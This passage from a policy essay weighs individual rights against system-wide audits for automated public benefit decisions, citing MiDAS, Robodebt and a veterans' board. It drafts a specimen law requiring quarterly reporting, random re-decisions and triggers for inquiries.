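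The board was measuring its own performance, and its funding depended partly on the results. Finding more errors would have made it look worse. Ames once ran the review team, and he and his colleagues conclude that accuracy needs outside intervention and oversight by the people affected, as well as internal management. The episode supports Mashaw's view that somebody should check all kinds of decisions, but it is also a strong reason not to let the agency alone decide what counts as an error.

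### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn that individual explanations could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy but are no better off. They compare this with online consent, which once protected privacy but now mainly protects companies, as people agree to policies they haven't read and can't negotiate. A right to explanation could also fail to protect people if few use it and the explanations rarely help those who do. Edwards and Veale note that journalists and insiders have been the main effective users of the right to obtain one's own data.

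They would keep the right but reduce the burden on individuals. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, Ms Lind could ask a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf. Article 80(2) lets countries allow such organisations to act without a request from an affected person. An organisation could then investigate a pattern that no tenant had noticed, but it would need access to the agency's data and models. Edwards and Veale suggest providing this access in secure facilities, like those where statistics offices let outside researchers analyse sensitive records.

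Aggregate duties can create the same illusion, as the veterans' board's accuracy rate may have done in Congress.

### A right to a better machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects the idea that people are generally entitled to have a human decide their case. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds none of them sufficient:

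- Human decisions might be more accurate. But in many studies of statistical tools, letting people override the tool added more errors than it removed.
- People might need to take part and give their reasons. But those with money and confidence are likelier to appeal, whether or not the decision was wrong.
- The state might owe people a reasoned decision about them as individuals. But human officials often give no reasons, and they generalise too.
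- Human decisions might limit the power of the state. But scattered individuals are unlikely to achieve this by using their rights one at a time.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he explains that the complaint would be about the whole tool, which might make too many errors, concentrate them on vulnerable people or fall short of the best available technology. An ombudsman or a compulsory audit would enforce the right, because the people who sue are not a representative sample of those the tool has wronged. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarises his argument sympathetically. We have no reason to prefer people's errors to machines' errors unless the machines' errors are harder to fix.

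Huq's example from Michigan supports audits more clearly than it supports human review. From 2013 to 2015, a system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of those labels were wrong. When people worked with MiDAS, about 44 per cent of fraud findings were wrong. Huq calls this not much better than flipping a coin, but it is about half the error rate of the system alone. People may have handled different claims from those MiDAS decided alone, so the figures don't prove that human review helped. Either error rate would have been high enough for the system to fail an audit.

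Huq's proposal also doesn't guard against gradual loss of control. The housing program could be extremely well calibrated even as the agency lost everyone able to question it. Huq accepts that a place in government where someone can second-guess lawmakers can be valuable, but argues that it need not be with the caseworker. If he is right, a legislature has to create that place elsewhere, and an accuracy audit won't show whether it has.

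### Reasons to keep the individual right

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues for combining individual rights with regulation of whole systems, because people object to automated decisions for different reasons. They have concerns about dignity, about whether the reasoning is legitimate, and about consequences such as error and bias. Kaminski thinks only individual rights can fully address the concerns about dignity and legitimacy.

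Ms Lind's case shows why dignity matters. Suppose an auditor finds that the program makes fewer mistakes than any alternative. The agency could tell Ms Lind this and decline to discuss her October pay. It would then be treating a mistake in her case as acceptable without checking whether there was one. Huq is right that every system makes mistakes, but this doesn't entitle an agency to ignore one that a claimant points out.

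The individual right also corrects mistakes that an audit would miss. An auditor who samples a few hundred claims will probably never see a particular claimant's file, and only she may know that part of her October pay was a bonus. She also has a strong motive to pursue the mistake because she needs the allowance, whereas an auditor can lose interest or funding. *Binary Governance* adds that the public may find one person's story of discrimination more palatable than an agency's statistics, and that such stories can influence policy.

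Individual rights and aggregate duties can conflict, because an agency that settles a case helps the claimant but also removes a reason to fix the system. A good combination therefore ensures that whoever oversees the whole system learns what individual cases reveal.

Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, propose using the assessments that the GDPR already requires for high-risk processing. An agency would use them to produce "multi-layered explanations". An earlier version of the paper, *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, describes layers for the algorithm in general, for groups and for individual decisions. At the housing agency, they might look like this:

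| Layer | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The system | The program forecasts a year's income from three months of pay, and the agency installed the current version in September |
| Groups | The program refuses 14 per cent of all claims, but 31 per cent of claims from tenants with two jobs |
| The person | Why the program refused Ms Lind, and the legal basis for refusing her |

The group layer would help both Ms Lind and the legislator. Ms Lind has two jobs, so she could ask in her appeal whether forecasts for people with two jobs usually turn out too high. Impact assessments are a weak source for this information because agencies write them before a system goes into use, when there are no results to report. Edwards and Veale also point out that the GDPR doesn't require agencies to publish them. The group layer needs figures that the agency collects while the system is running.

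### A specimen duty

The hypothetical law below would produce those figures and apply alongside the individual right. Its numbers are starting points that a legislature would need to adjust.

> 1. Every public agency that uses a decision system to grant, refuse, reduce or reclaim benefits must report on it, even if a company runs the system.
>
> 2. The agency must publish a report every quarter and keep all earlier reports available. If it changes a definition, it must also publish the figures under the old definition for one year.
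>
> 3. Each report must contain:
>
> - *Version log.* Every change to the model, data or decision rule, with its date, the official who approved it, and the results of running the old and new versions on the same claims.
> - *Volumes.* Numbers of applications, withdrawals, grants, refusals, appeals and successful appeals.
> - *Outcomes by group.* The same numbers by age, sex, nationality, disability, household type and type of work.
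> - *Human role.* How many decisions no official examined, how many recommendations officials changed and in which direction, how long they spent on each file, and how many staff can decide claims without the system.
> - *Shared suppliers.* Who supplies the model and the data, which other agencies use them, and how long the agency would need to replace them.
>
> 4. Agencies must send their decisions to the National Audit Office, with a code in place of each person's name. Every year the Office must publish how many people several agencies refused, and which suppliers those agencies shared.
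>
> 5. Every quarter the Office must choose 200 refusals and 200 grants at random from each system and have its own staff decide them again. It must also run planted-case tests and publish the results of both.
>
> 6. The Office must open an inquiry if:
>
> - any refusal rate differs from its rate in a fixed reference year by more than two percentage points, and by more than chance would produce once in a thousand comparisons;
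> - officials miss more than a fifth of planted errors; or
> - a court or tribunal finds a fault that could affect other people's cases.
>
> 7. In an inquiry, the Office may inspect the model and question the agency's staff and suppliers. If the agency cannot justify what the Office finds, the Office may order it to restore an earlier version or stop automated refusals. The Office must report the outcome to Parliament.
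>
> 8. Every decision letter must state which version of the system the agency used and whether an official examined the case.

The fixed reference year in clause 6 is meant to catch slow changes. Suppose the refusal rate is 9 per cent in the reference year and then climbs steadily to 14 per cent over the next twelve months. The quarterly rates would be about 9.6, 10.9, 12.1 and 13.4 per cent. No quarter is two points above the one before, so an office that compared only neighbouring quarters would never open an inquiry. But by the third quarter, the rate is 3.1 points higher than in the reference year. The version log would then help show whether new software was responsible.

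The one-in-a-thousand condition limits false alarms. If the agency reports 100 refusal rates each quarter and the Office applies the usual 5 per cent test to each, chance alone would produce about five alarms a quarter. The one-in-a-thousand test would produce about one every two and a half years.

A strict trigger makes problems in small groups harder to detect, and averages can also hide them. If 500 people in a group apply each quarter and the agency refused 10 per cent of them in the reference year, the refusal rate would have to reach about 16 per cent to trigger an inquiry. An individual case can fill this gap, because under clause 6 one tribunal ruling is enough to start an inquiry, however small the group. This rule would have suited Robodebt, because its fault was visible in a single file.

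### Agencies that prefer not to know

Officials will try to keep their figures below any threshold. Mashaw considered requiring all disability judges to grant, say, 30 to 40 per cent of claims. This would almost eliminate the differences between judges, but he objected that claimants would be competing for benefits to which the law entitled them individually. A target for the override rate would have a similar fault, because officials could meet it by overriding correct recommendations. The specimen therefore sets no such target and makes the Audit Office responsible for finding errors.

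The letters required by clause 8 provide another check. If an agency reported that officials examined every refusal, a tenants' association could disprove it by collecting letters that state the opposite. French law already requires something close to this. Edwards and Veale describe a 2017 decree that requires public bodies to explain, on request, how much and in what way an algorithm contributed to a decision about a person.

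None of this would stop an agency from falsely recording that an official had examined a file. Yet *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts to regulate government algorithms worldwide. The specimen therefore includes tests of reviewers as well as counts of reviews.

An agency may also keep a system secret for its own benefit. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats decision-makers as the public's agents, who may put their own interests first. Decision-makers might claim that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people cheat, when they want to hide bias or poor work. Michigan's agency had a financial reason not to look for errors, because fraud penalties raised its revenue from $3 million to $69 million.

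Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages. Error rates and results for each group don't help applicants cheat or competitors copy a model, so decision-makers have little excuse for withholding them. If the errors are mostly in one direction, or outcomes differ greatly between groups, the law should require the decision-maker to disclose more unless it can show good reason not to. The specimen follows this approach by sampling grants and refusals separately and giving the Office access to the model only in an inquiry. Keeping technical details for the inquiry would also avoid overwhelming the public with material that, as Pamuk warns, only experts can interpret.

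When an agency uses private suppliers, it can be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, calls this a problem of "many hands", in which several organisations each make some of the choices and trade secrecy hides who made which. Clause 1 therefore makes the agency answerable for the whole system. An agency that could not get the facts from its supplier would have a reason to require them in its next contract.

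### Power to act on the figures

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, have argued that disclosure changes little when nobody has the power to impose consequences. Critics inside the government questioned the veterans' board's accuracy rate, for example, including the department's general counsel in 2010. In 2017 about 100 staff lawyers told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the board's management. In 2019 the board was still reporting an accuracy rate of 94 per cent, according to Stanford News.

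Clause 7 gives the Audit Office real power, but the Office would also need money and technical staff. Edwards and Veale found that Europe's data protection authorities were badly short of both. Deciding 1,600 claims again each year would repeat 4 per cent of the housing agency's work, close to the 5 per cent that the veterans' board checked. A small agency could not justify the same sample, so the Office would have to check its decisions less often.

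Clause 4 is the most sensitive part, and it raises the same privacy worries as the US database of share trades. Replacing a name with a code offers limited protection to someone with an unusual history. The kind of secure facility that Edwards and Veale describe would reduce the risk. A legislature could also start with agencies that use the same supplier, where shared errors are most likely.

Some parts of the specimen have a record, and others appear to be untried as public duties, although agencies may already do them privately.

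| Part of the specimen | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Volumes and outcomes by group | Yes, in US mortgage lending, where the figures have supported enforcement |
| Version log | Canada's visa department keeps change logs but doesn't publish them; a public log with comparative results appears untried |
| Human role | Partly, in confidential mortgage data; published planted-case results appear untried |
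| Shared suppliers and records linked across agencies | Linked records exist for US share trading, and researchers have linked applications to many employers; a duty on benefit agencies appears untried |
| Checking a random sample | Yes, by the veterans' board itself, without success; the specimen's outside version is untested |
| Thresholds for an inquiry | US regulators use one for differences between groups in hiring; the specimen's combination is untested |
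| Individual rulings that lead to wider action | Australia's new tribunal must report systemic problems to ministers, but only since October 2024 |
| Power to change the system | Yes, in Massachusetts, which banned prior authorization for many treatments after analysing insurers' data |

A government could test the new parts before imposing them everywhere. Researchers could evaluate the veterans' programme so well because the board had chosen cases at random. A legislature could apply the duty for two years to half of an agency's regional offices, chosen at random, while the Audit Office measured errors in all of them. If the offices that had to report made no fewer serious errors than the others and kept no more staff who could decide claims unaided, the legislature would need to change the duty before extending it to other agencies.
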